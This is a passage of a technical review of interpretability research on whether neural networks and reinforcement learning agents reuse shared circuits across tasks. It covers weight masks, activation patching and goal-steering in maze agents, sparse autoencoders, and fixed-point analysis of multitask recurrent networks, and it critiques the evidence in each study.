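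They also checked whether the method was reliable. When they trained two masks on the same task with different random choices, about 93% of the weights in either mask were in both. To confirm that the method could detect sharing, they took the network that had learned two separate adders and copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other. This made the two sums identical to the hidden layers, where the masks correctly showed almost perfect sharing.

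Without that edit, the networks mostly failed to reuse their parts. The two adders are the simplest case, but the same thing happened with handwritten digits. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on 11 versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. The first layer could undo the scrambling, leaving every later layer free for reuse, and they reset it each time so that it always had room to do this. Complete reuse would have meant 100% sharing in the later layers, but sharing stayed below 20% until the network began to run out of unused weights. Starting each new mask with a strong preference for old weights increased sharing considerably, so the network could share weights but didn't by default.

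Their explanation is that it's hard for an ordinary network to send information to the right place without also changing it. To reuse an adder, the network has to deliver both pairs of numbers to it in the same format, but the weights that deliver the numbers also transform them, so learning a second adder may be easier. Similarly, to reuse one path-finder, the key-fetcher would have to deliver the positions of the red and blue keys to it in the same format.

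In the double-addition networks, Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer weights that one sum's mask had selected, but left the input and output layers whole. Accuracy stayed around 90% on both sums, including the one whose weights they had removed. The hidden layers apparently contained several subnetworks that could each do the task. So a mask finds one subnetwork that is enough for a task, but there may be others, and the full network may rely mainly on one of those.

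### Masks for parts of a task

A mask for a whole task mixes everything the task needs, from reading the input to choosing the output. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subnetworks that each handle one part of a task. They used supervised learning to train networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one version, three pictures showed one shape both inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by memorising what the right combination looks like.

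The researchers trained one mask on "inside" alone and another on "touching" alone. If the network checks the two conditions separately, the "inside" subnetwork should do better when the odd picture fails on "inside" than when it fails on "touching". Removing that subnetwork from the full network should reverse this pattern.

The experiments covered two image-recognition networks and a small language model, which had to spot sentences with mismatched grammar. The subnetworks showed the expected preference in every case, and the removal test often gave the expected result too. Some networks had a separate part for only one of the rule's two conditions. For example, when the rule depended on whether shapes touched and how many there were, the image network ResNet50 had a removable part for touching, but its counting seemed to be spread more widely.

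As a control, Lepori and colleagues ran the same mask training on networks with random weights. It still found subnetworks that could do one job and not the other, but the random networks did not reproduce the removal pattern. Removing the subnetwork from the random ResNet50 reduced accuracy to chance on everything, and removing it from the random language model often did more damage to the wrong condition. The removal test is therefore better evidence of a learned mechanism than a subnetwork's own performance, but three of the six ResNet50 results did not differ significantly from the random control.

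The comparison with random networks also probably favors the trained networks, though it's hard to know by how much. For each trained network, the researchers tried several settings for the mask training and kept the one that produced the strongest removal pattern on validation data. They used the same settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search.

Csordás and colleagues found little reuse and Lepori and colleagues found modular subnetworks, but these findings are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Lepori and colleagues showed that a network can keep two different operations apart. They didn't test whether it reuses one operation across two tasks, which the networks in the earlier study failed to do. A network with two adders and a separate multiplier would fit both sets of results.

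For a multi-task agent, it would help to combine the two approaches. A researcher could train a mask for getting round walls using only episodes of "fetch the red key", then test it on episodes of "fetch the blue key", rather than training a separate mask for each task. A positive result would still need the swapping tests described later, but it would identify what the tasks might share.

### Masks for an underwater agent

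Liu and colleagues applied masks to Double DQN agents that Laux and colleagues had designed for monitoring reefs. A DQN is a neural network that learns Q-values. The double version reduces overestimates of these values by using one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value.

The simpler of the two environments was the grid world of coloured objects described earlier, built with the MiniGrid toolkit. The agent could move forward or turn and saw only its immediate surroundings. It received a large penalty for bumping into a wall or an object of another colour. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

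The other environment used HoloOcean, an underwater simulator. A torpedo-shaped vehicle searched for one of four types of organism, which differed only in colour. It received a reward of 1,000 for finding them all and a penalty of 1,000 for straying too far. A simulated detector gave it counts of the nearby organisms of each type, so it didn't have to recognise them by sight. The network for this environment had two hidden layers of 128 units.

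Liu and colleagues trained a mask for each target colour and compared the results. The middle two rows of the table leave out weights that no task used:

| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Remaining weights shared by all tasks | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights attached to the cue | 81.25% | 85.46% |

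They concluded that the networks rely on substantial shared knowledge and use the cue to tell tasks apart. They also argued that the shared weights are probably not redundant, because the training would have removed redundant weights.

In MiniGrid, each mask generally worked best on its own task. The red and purple masks performed almost as well as the full network, but the blue one was weaker and less consistent. The HoloOcean masks matched their full network, but that network performed poorly itself.

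### Does this show shared knowledge?

The results are consistent with a shared core that the cue switches between targets, but we would also expect them if the masks had removed too few weights. The masks kept roughly 85% of the weights in the MiniGrid network and two-thirds in the HoloOcean network. Masks that keep this many weights overlap a great deal even when the weights are chosen at random, though by less than 97%.

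Liu and colleagues argue that training would have removed redundant weights, but this holds only if the penalty was strong enough, and they don't report its strength, $\lambda$. The output error also makes weights harder to remove, because a mask has to reproduce the value of every action, while the agent's behaviour depends only on which value is highest. If the full network gives two actions values of 5 and 4 and the masked one gives them 3 and 2, the agent behaves identically, but each squared error is 4. With rewards as large as 1,000, such errors could easily outweigh a modest penalty.

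The layout of the HoloOcean inputs suggests that something did go wrong. As Laux and colleagues describe it, the network has about 23,500 weights. Each of the four types of organism has eight inputs that count what is nearby, and each input feeds 128 units, which makes about 4,100 weights. An agent looking for red organisms gains nothing from finding blue ones, so a good agent should have little use for the blue counts, unless blue organisms serve as landmarks. Many of these 4,100 weights should therefore be specific to one task. But the reported percentages imply only about 230 task-specific weights in the whole network, and about 195 of those are attached to the cue.

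Either the masks kept thousands of weights that their tasks didn't need, or the cue for which type to find had little effect on the agent's behavior. The second explanation fits the agent's similar, mediocre performance on every task. If the cue had no effect at all, the agent would use the same weights for every task, and the masks would reproduce this overlap because they are trained to match the network's output, not to complete the task.

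The finding about the cue is also weaker than it looks. In the worked example above, a weight leading out of the red slot dropped out of the blue mask because its input was always zero on the blue task. The same applies to every colour here, so the one-hot cue almost guarantees that cue weights will make up most of the task-specific group. It also explains why masks did worse on other tasks. The red mask has probably lost the connections from the grey slot, so on the grey task the rest of the network receives no signal that grey is the target.

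The MiniGrid result is better evidence, because that agent did learn its tasks. If it had learned a separate navigation system for each colour, properly calibrated masks should have marked far more than 1.58% of the weights as task-specific. I consider this modest evidence against fully separate modules. But the tasks differed only in the target's colour, so the overlap could consist largely of weights that process the grid and select among the three actions. The network was also very small, which tends to increase sharing.

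Descriptions of the MiniGrid agent also conflict. Liu and colleagues list blue and purple among its training tasks, but Laux and colleagues held out exactly those two colours. Liu and colleagues may have used a different training run. If they didn't, the blue and purple masks are for tasks the agent never learned.

Liu and colleagues leave for future work a test that removes cue weights at random from the full network. It would show how much the agent depends on its cue, which is unclear in HoloOcean, but it wouldn't show what the shared weights do. Repeating the mask training at several penalties, with two or more masks per task, would be more useful for that. A difference of 1.5% between tasks means little if two masks for the same task differ by as much, and masks for the same task differed by about 7% in the image networks that Csordás and colleagues tested.

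### A much smaller subnetwork

Masks can also remove almost all of a network's parameters. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) studied an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses a recurrent network to remember what it has seen. They looked for the parts that store a memory and act on it. The smallest subnetwork kept 0.16% of the original parameters and still performed the task as well as the full agent.

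This result shows that a mask can isolate a tiny part of a reinforcement learning agent without hurting its performance. The reef agents might not tolerate such heavy pruning, since DreamerV3 is a different kind of agent and its task was different. If two tasks each needed only 0.16% of a network, a large overlap between their masks would be much harder to dismiss as chance than an overlap between masks that keep most of the network.

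Sobotka and colleagues also used the subnetwork they found to edit the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%. This is stronger evidence than the mask's performance alone, because it shows that changing these parts changes the agent's behaviour predictably. The subnetwork controlled how the agent used its memory to reach a goal, but it may not represent the goal itself. An agent that remembers where to turn may have no separate record of the goal.

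They also found that the subnetworks appeared early in training, and that applying them as masks could improve agents that hadn't finished learning. This improvement makes the masks harder to interpret, because a mask that improves an agent has done more than locate an ability that already worked. It may have removed interference from other weights, or the choice of weights may itself have supplied part of the skill, as it did in the random networks that Lepori and colleagues tested.

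## Finding activity that several goals share

A mask picks out weights that are enough for a task. Another way to look for shared parts is to record the network's activity, with its weights unchanged, while varying only the agent's target. Parts that respond the same way to every target are candidates for shared circuits, while those that respond differently may carry information about which target the agent is pursuing.

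Researchers usually record *channels*, the spatial maps of activity that a layer of a convolutional network produces. Each channel has one number for each patch of the image. For the key-fetcher, the researcher would let the agent walk to the red key once and record every channel at every step. They would then replay the same walk with the cue set to blue and record again. The walls, route and timing are identical in both recordings, so any difference comes from the cue. The researcher would then edit the channels that differ, let the agent act freely and watch where it goes. This last step is needed to tell whether the agent uses the difference to choose where to go.

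If an agent has no cue, the researcher instead swaps the object at the end of the route. This comparison is weaker because the swap also changes the image. A channel may respond differently to a blue key and a green one just because they are different colours.

### Channels that track a piece of cheese

Mini and colleagues did an early version of this in 2023 with an agent that had only one kind of object to find. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

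The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers each. They identified by eye 11 channels whose activity tracked the cheese. (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Trim and Grayston (2024), found no single map that did this in the early layers of the same family of networks.) The researchers then replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activity from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activity from a maze with cheese elsewhere should change the agent's route.

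They tested this in 200 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent's preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry the cheese's location along with some other information.

As a control, the researchers repeated the replacement with 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities across all the open squares of 30 mazes:

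| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved, which supports the hypothesis. But the difference is small, and these channels also had more effect than the random ones when the cheese didn't move. The researchers suggest they may have picked channels that influence the agent more in general.

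They also tried to write in a new target. Setting a single number in channel 55 to +5.5, out of 32,768 numbers in the layer, often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated, for each target square,

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}$ are the actions along the shortest path. $P$ is a kind of average probability per step. In 13×13 mazes it averaged 0.647 after the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 after a weaker edit to all 11 channels. These are not success rates. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a single deviation only about 3% of the time, although it might wander and still arrive.

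Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, and Mini and colleagues concluded that other circuits must also track the cheese. That seems likely, but a hand-made edit only roughly copies the pattern that real cheese produces, which may explain part of the difference.

Their other method was to record the activity with and without the cheese and take the difference, which they called the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and in some mazes had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. So the vector seems to represent something like cheese at a particular location rather than a general goal of getting cheese.

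Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the agent's pull towards that corner. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. A single shared map of attractive places would give the same result, with one edit erasing a place and the other adding one, so this doesn't show that the two goals have separate circuits.

### Four targets in one agent

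*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis posted in April 2026, extends this work to an agent with four targets. In the full version of Heist, the agent must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem. These are stages of one task rather than separate tasks, but one network still has to pursue four different objects without a cue for which comes next.

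The network had five convolutional layers, a third as many as the cheese agent had. It trained with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels and mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

For the comparison, the author put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. The agent made a single walk, and at each step the author recorded the network's response to four versions of the view, one per object. Each channel's activity was then reduced to its mean,

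$$m_k^{e}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}A_k^{e}(x,y,t)$$

where $A_k^{e}(x,y,t)$ is the activity of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and step $t$ when the object is $e$, and $N$ is the number of positions in the map.

The same channels were active for all four objects, at a different level for each, although the author had expected some channels to respond only to particular objects. The four traces rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a. The author concluded that the network encodes its target in the activity level of shared channels.

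The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a correlation ignores any constant difference between two traces, and the four recordings differ in only one object. For example, a channel might respond to the scenery with 10, 8, 6 and 4 as the agent walks, and add 3 whenever a blue key is in view. Its trace would be 13, 11, 9, 7 for the blue key and 10, 8, 6, 4 for the other objects. These traces are perfectly correlated, but the channel only distinguishes a blue key from other targets. Even an untrained network would probably produce separated, highly correlated traces, because random filters also respond to colour. Running the same comparison on an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

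### Shifting a whole layer

If activity levels encode the target, changing the levels should change the target. The author tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm, by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. These were some of the results:

| Layer | Number added | Object | How often the agent collected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
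| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

An agent that picked an arm at random would collect each object at most 25% of the time. The green and red results are far above that rate, but the gem result in conv2a is not. Steering the agent to the gem worked best in the first layer, conv1a, where the best offset succeeded 50% of the time.

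Adding one number everywhere sounds like turning a dial, but its effect on the rest of the network is more complicated. Suppose the next layer is a convolution with weights $W$. Ignoring the edges of the map and any nonlinearity in between, adding $b$ to every activation changes the input to the next layer's channel $j$ by

$$\Delta_j=b\sum_{i,u,v}W_{j,i,u,v}$$

where $i$ runs over the incoming channels and $u,v$ over positions in the filter. If the weights into one channel sum to 2 and those into another sum to −1, an offset of 4.8 raises the first by 9.6 and lowers the second by 4.8. One number therefore becomes a different push on each channel downstream. This may be why it is hard to predict which offset will select which object, as the author acknowledges.

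The author's explanation is that activity rises during the game, so a positive offset makes the network respond as if the game were further along, when the green key is next. This fits the switch from blue to green. But by the same reasoning, a still larger offset should select the red key. In conv4a, the agent instead went for red most often at an offset of −5.8. The author is unsure why, but suggests that the signal may wrap around.

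The experiment is better evidence for shared navigation. The agent still reached objects after the edit, although it failed more often at extreme offsets, so whatever moves it towards the blue key can apparently also move it towards the green one. But a cross with one object in each arm requires little navigation, so a harder maze would be a better test.

### A map of places to visit

The Heist study then looked at how activity changed over whole episodes. In the channels that varied most, the mean jumped whenever the agent collected something. The maps showed strongly negative activity over the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. Once the agent collected an object, the activity around it went to nearly zero, which raised the mean. The study calls this pattern *spatial gating*. In channel 18 of conv4a, the mean rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode.

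To test it, the author set the activity to zero in three regions of the cross maze. The walls were unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining region every time. By removing channels from the intervention one at a time, the author found that zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of a region in every trial. Removing one more lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

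This is the study's strongest causal result, partly because these channels are sometimes zero in ordinary play. By contrast, most of the successful edits to single channels required values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, and the offsets pushed the network into unusual states. Even so, a map with three blank arms at the start of an episode may be unusual as a whole.

The study gives two conflicting descriptions of the negative activity, that it marks places of interest and that it suppresses future objectives. If it suppressed future objectives, setting it to zero should have made those places more attractive. The agent avoided them, so the first description fits better.

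The author also shuffled the objects between the arms. The agent avoided a zeroed arm whichever object was in it, so the effect depends on the location, not the object. This suggests that the different activity levels in the T-shaped maze could reflect how much of the game is left, without encoding the blue key as a target. In ordinary play, a visible blue key means that most of the game is still ahead, while a gem with no keys means that it is nearly over.

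Activity in robot policies trained on demonstrations instead of rewards is similarly tied to particular places. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's internal activity while a robot arm did one task, moved the object 10–15 cm, and injected the recording while the policy was instructed to do something else. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had been.

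### Do these channels encode a goal?

If the goal is "get the green key", the shuffling test is evidence against the 13 channels encoding it. The same edit keeps the agent away from whatever object is there, whether a green key, a red key or a gem. Something besides these channels must help make the agent prefer blue to green.

The claim is better supported when the goal is a place. The network uses the map to choose its actions, and changing the map sends the agent somewhere else. A map like this could also be the core of a shared circuit, with earlier layers turning "blue key" into a position and later layers turning that position into steps. This reuse would be useful because every target would pass through the same map.

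However, the map seems to mark everywhere the agent still has to go, not just its current goal. Zeroing parts of it also only removes options. An agent that can't detect anything in three arms may go down the fourth even if the edit didn't set a target there, much as subtracting the cheese vector often just hid the cheese. A more informative test would be to zero the activity for every arm that contains an object, write negative activity into an empty arm, and see whether the agent goes there. The cheese agent partly passed a similar test, since editing channel 55 could draw it to empty squares.

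Redirecting an agent also doesn't show that it plans towards a target. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* found no goal-directed reasoning capability that could be retargeted in an agent playing the survival game Craftax, but found evidence of "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes".

The Heist results also come from one game and one small network, mostly at a single checkpoint. The pattern of negative regions persisted at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted. The set of 13 channels is therefore best treated as specific to one checkpoint, while the pattern is more likely to be a lasting feature of this agent.

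### Where the target turns into a direction

A shared map needs something before it that recognises objects and something after it that chooses moves. To look for this division, the author trained linear probes on each layer, one to predict the agent's current target and one to predict the direction it should move in:

| Accuracy on | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
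| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The layers named "fc" are fully connected and come after the convolutional ones. The author treats the scores in fc3, and the direction score in conv1a, as equivalent to random guessing.

The author infers that the network works in two stages, first identifying the target and then planning how to reach it. The target scores fit this well, since they peak in the convolutional layers and then fall. The direction scores fit less well because they are almost as high in conv3a as in fc2, with a dip in between, so they show no clear point where planning starts.

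The high target scores also don't show that these layers represent a goal. The target in Heist tends to change only when the scene does, so the probe may be detecting keys rather than the agent's goal. Levels in which the agent goes for a different object first would distinguish between these explanations, and the agent does this about 7% of the time in the cross maze.

The low probe scores for conv1a and fc3 are puzzling. Individual channels in conv1a reportedly identified particular objects with over 90% accuracy (five channels for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem). A linear probe on the whole layer takes all of these channels as input, so it should do at least as well as the best of them. Either that probe trained badly or the single-channel scores are misleading. For instance, a probe that always predicted "blue" would be right about every blue key. As for fc3,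 if it produces the final action probabilities, it's odd that a probe couldn't recover the direction from it.

If the detectors in conv1a are real, the network has separate parts for different objects early on and shared channels later. We would expect this from a common core, and it would also explain why steering the agent towards the gem worked best in the first layer.

### Separating mixed channels with sparse autoencoders

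A channel that responds to several targets may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to unrelated things rather than to something the targets have in common. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for splitting such a channel into several that each respond to only one concept.

Polysemantic channels can easily produce the Heist pattern. Suppose a layer has just two channels and represents the three keys as follows:

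| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue key | 1 | 0 |
| Green key | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Red key | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Together, the two channels give each key its own direction, at 120 degrees to the others. Channel 2 on its own looks like a shared channel that encodes the target by its level, because its level differs for each key. If the target were really encoded that way, the keys would all lie along one direction, for example at (0.9, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2).

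A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for telling these cases apart. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features", each with its own direction. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. The autoencoder has more features than the layer has coordinates, so each quantity may get its own feature.

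If $x$ is the layer's activity, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $z$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activities, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once. A good autoencoder should learn one feature per key when the three keys are at 120 degrees, and a single feature that is stronger for some keys than for others when the agent uses the level code.

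The Heist study trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When the reconstruction replaced the real activity, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. The features behaved much like the original channels. Their levels differed between stages of the game in the same way, and editing a single feature could redirect the agent with respect to several objects. The study concluded that the shared channels are not polysemantic.

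This conclusion is too strong, because an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer perfectly without separating anything. Any number $x$ equals $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, so two features are enough to copy one channel. Copying a layer of 32 channels would take 64 features, and an autoencoder with four times as many features as channels has 128. The copies would contain the same mixtures as the channels. The sparsity penalty is supposed to discourage such copying, but the post reports no measure of sparsity. If the penalty was too weak, one would expect the autoencoder to explain nearly all of the variance, as it did.

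Good reconstruction is generally a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. On real activity from language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, including 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their features. Heist has only a few objects, and its autoencoders had a much smaller ratio of features to coordinates, so recovery may be easier there. But failing to find separate features for the keys is only weak evidence that there are none.

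Another problem with the editing test is that changing a feature might affect the agent's pursuit of several objects only because each object was at an edited location. The test involved setting one feature to a chosen value at one location and recording which object the agent then pursued, and we already know that edits to these layers can work by changing how attractive a place is. It would be better to leave the features unedited and compare their activity when different objects appear in the same place. This would reveal whether a feature responds only to the blue key.

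Removing features one at a time can also fail to show what they do. In the robot policies that Grant and colleagues studied, removing a single feature had no effect on success for 28–92% of concept-task combinations. They attribute this to several features carrying the same information.

### The same features under two rules

The same tool can look for sharing between tasks that use the same objects in different ways. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small transformer that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules:

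| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent first learned to imitate successful moves and then trained by reinforcement learning. Nothing tells it which rule applies, but it observes whether the game accepts each move. It can try one rule and switch after a rejection, and it does this in the example episodes with its weights frozen. Unlike the agent with alternating rewards described earlier, this one can switch between tasks without further training.

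The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activity at the moments when it chose a move. They then looked for features that were active mainly for one shape or one bucket. In an episode under rule 1, the agent tried putting a triangle in bucket 2, and the "triangle" and "bucket 2" features became active together. After the game rejected the move, the agent put a triangle in bucket 3, and the "triangle" features became active with the "bucket 3" features instead. The agent seems to reuse the same shape and bucket features across rules, combining them differently under each one.

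But each label refers to a *group* of features, and the researchers recorded only the most active feature in the group. The "triangle" group could contain one feature for "triangle to bucket 2" and another for "triangle to bucket 3", so the group would be active under both rules even if no single feature was. Some features are this specific. One was active when the agent successfully put squares in bucket 2, which is correct only under rule 1, and it could count as both a "square" feature and a "bucket 2" feature.

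The groups also matched shapes and buckets only loosely. In the researchers' main summary, the bucket groups were active for every decision that involved the relevant bucket, but when a group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time. The corresponding figures for the shape groups were 79% and 72%. Part of the match may also come from the autoencoder's training, since it was trained to predict the agent's action preferences as well as to reconstruct the agent's activity.

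A direct test of sharing would score each feature separately under each rule. A shared "triangle" feature should be active for triangles under both rules, whichever bucket the agent chooses, while a feature for one rule's move should be active mainly when the agent is following that rule. Tan and colleagues also didn't edit any features, so even a feature that passed this test might not affect the agent's moves.

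## Grouping units by their part in many tasks

Computational neuroscientists also look for sharing between tasks by scoring each part of a network on each task, but they score every unit and cover many tasks at once. They mostly study recurrent networks, in which the activity at one step feeds into the next, so the network can remember. They measure how much each unit's activity varies within each task, group units that have similar patterns of variation across tasks, then disable one group at a time to see which tasks the network then fails.

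Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. In 2024, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo refined it and worked out what some of the groups do (*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*).

### A small example

Suppose a network has four units and three tasks. In every trial, a dot appears on the left or the right. In "go", the network points at the dot while it is visible. In "memory", the dot disappears and the network points to where it was. In "memory-anti", the network points to the opposite side. A task cue specifies the task. The table gives each unit's activity for a left dot and then for a right dot:

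| Unit | Go | Memory | Memory-anti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |

If the two dots are equally common and produce activities $a$ and $b$, the variance is $((a-b)/2)^2$. Dividing each unit's variances by its largest one gives its profile:

| Unit | Variances | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
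| 2 | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 9 | 0, 0, 1 |

Units 2 and 3 form a cluster, although unit 3 varies less. They may store the answer during the delay in both memory tasks. Unit 1 probably drives the response, and unit 4 may help reverse the direction. If disabling units 2 and 3 ruins both memory tasks but not "go", this supports the idea that the two tasks share a memory.

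The profile misses steady activity. Unit 2 has a constant activity of 2 in "go", so its variance is zero, but the network might need that activity to keep unit 1 working. Driscoll and colleagues defend the measure by noting that their training penalised activity, so a unit was unlikely to be active for no reason. This supports taking high variance seriously, but it also implies that steady activity probably has a use. A unit could also have equal variance in two tasks while carrying the dot's position in one and something unrelated in the other, so a shared cluster is only a candidate for reuse.

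### Clusters in networks with 15 and 20 tasks

The 2019 study trained a network of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters of units. Disabling one cluster mainly hurt performance on tasks that required a response away from the stimulus. Two others each mattered for decisions about one of two kinds of stimulus. The clusters therefore seemed to correspond to operations that several tasks needed, rather than to individual tasks.

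Driscoll and colleagues used 15 similar tasks and split each one into periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding. The split is useful because a task may share its memory period with one task and its response period with another. In their main example, a network of 128 units, they lettered the clusters a to z. Disabling cluster c impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Disabling cluster f impaired "anti" tasks but barely changed the activity in the corresponding ordinary task. For two kinds of memory, they disabled a pair of neighbouring clusters together, because the algorithm's cut-off between clusters is somewhat arbitrary.

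The pattern of similarity between task periods was much more alike between trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so it doesn't just reflect the inputs. It also appeared in networks whose units could have negative activity, but their clusters didn't line up with individual units. Grouping single units in such a network can miss modules, as in the cognitive-task networks described at the start.

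### Dynamical motifs

A cluster shows which units matter for a set of tasks but not how they work. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues looked for *dynamical motifs*, patterns of activity over time that recur across tasks. Each motif carries out a particular computation, such as holding a remembered direction.

Write the activity of all the units at step $t$ as a list of numbers $h_t$. Without noise, the network follows

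$$h_{t+1}=F(h_t,u_t)=(1-\gamma)h_t+\gamma\,\sigma(W_{\text{rec}}h_t+W_{\text{in}}u_t+b)$$

where $u_t$ is the input, including the task cue, $W_{\text{rec}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are weights, $b$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is the units' activation function and $\gamma=0.2$ sets how quickly activity changes. The input stays the same throughout a period, so the researcher can search for *fixed points*, states that satisfy $h^*=F(h^*,u)$. A network that reaches one stays there.

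The behaviour near a fixed point shows what it is good for. Each step multiplies a small displacement in a given direction by a number $\lambda$:

- If $\lambda=0.5$, a displacement of 1 shrinks to about 0.03 in five steps. The network returns to the same state, which is useful for storing a category.
- If $\lambda=1.5$, the displacement grows to about 7.6. Small differences become large ones, which is useful for making a decision.
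- If $\lambda=1$, the displacement persists. A ring of fixed points with this property along the ring can store any direction on a circle, and is called a *ring attractor*.

In a task that required remembering a direction, the network's state settled on such a ring. During the delay, the ring lay at right angles to the output weights, so the stored direction produced no response. The signal to respond rotated the ring so that the stored direction could affect the output. Disabling cluster c largely prevented this rotation, which explains why it impaired only delayed responses.

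To test whether two tasks share a motif, the researchers gave the network a blend of the two tasks' cues, $(1-\alpha)u_1+\alpha u_2$. They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and followed the relevant fixed point. They counted the motif as shared if the fixed point moved smoothly and remained equally stable, and counted the motifs as distinct if it jumped or changed stability.

The ordinary and "anti" memory tasks shared a ring attractor that stored the direction of the *response*. Two categorisation tasks shared an unstable fixed point that pushed the network's state away from the category boundary. A delayed "anti" task and an immediate ordinary task shared neither fixed points nor most of their activity patterns during the stimulus.

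As Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, a jump doesn't prove that two motifs are distinct, because a different route between the cues might be smooth. Nor does a smooth route prove that the tasks share a motif, because if a network has just one stable fixed point for each possible input, that point will generally move smoothly between any two cues, whatever the tasks. The evidence for a shared motif is stronger when the structure is more distinctive, such as a ring, and when disabling the same units damages it in both tasks.

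Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. Csordás and colleagues found two adders, but this doesn't contradict the result, because the adders had separate inputs and outputs, while the tasks here mostly used the same ones.

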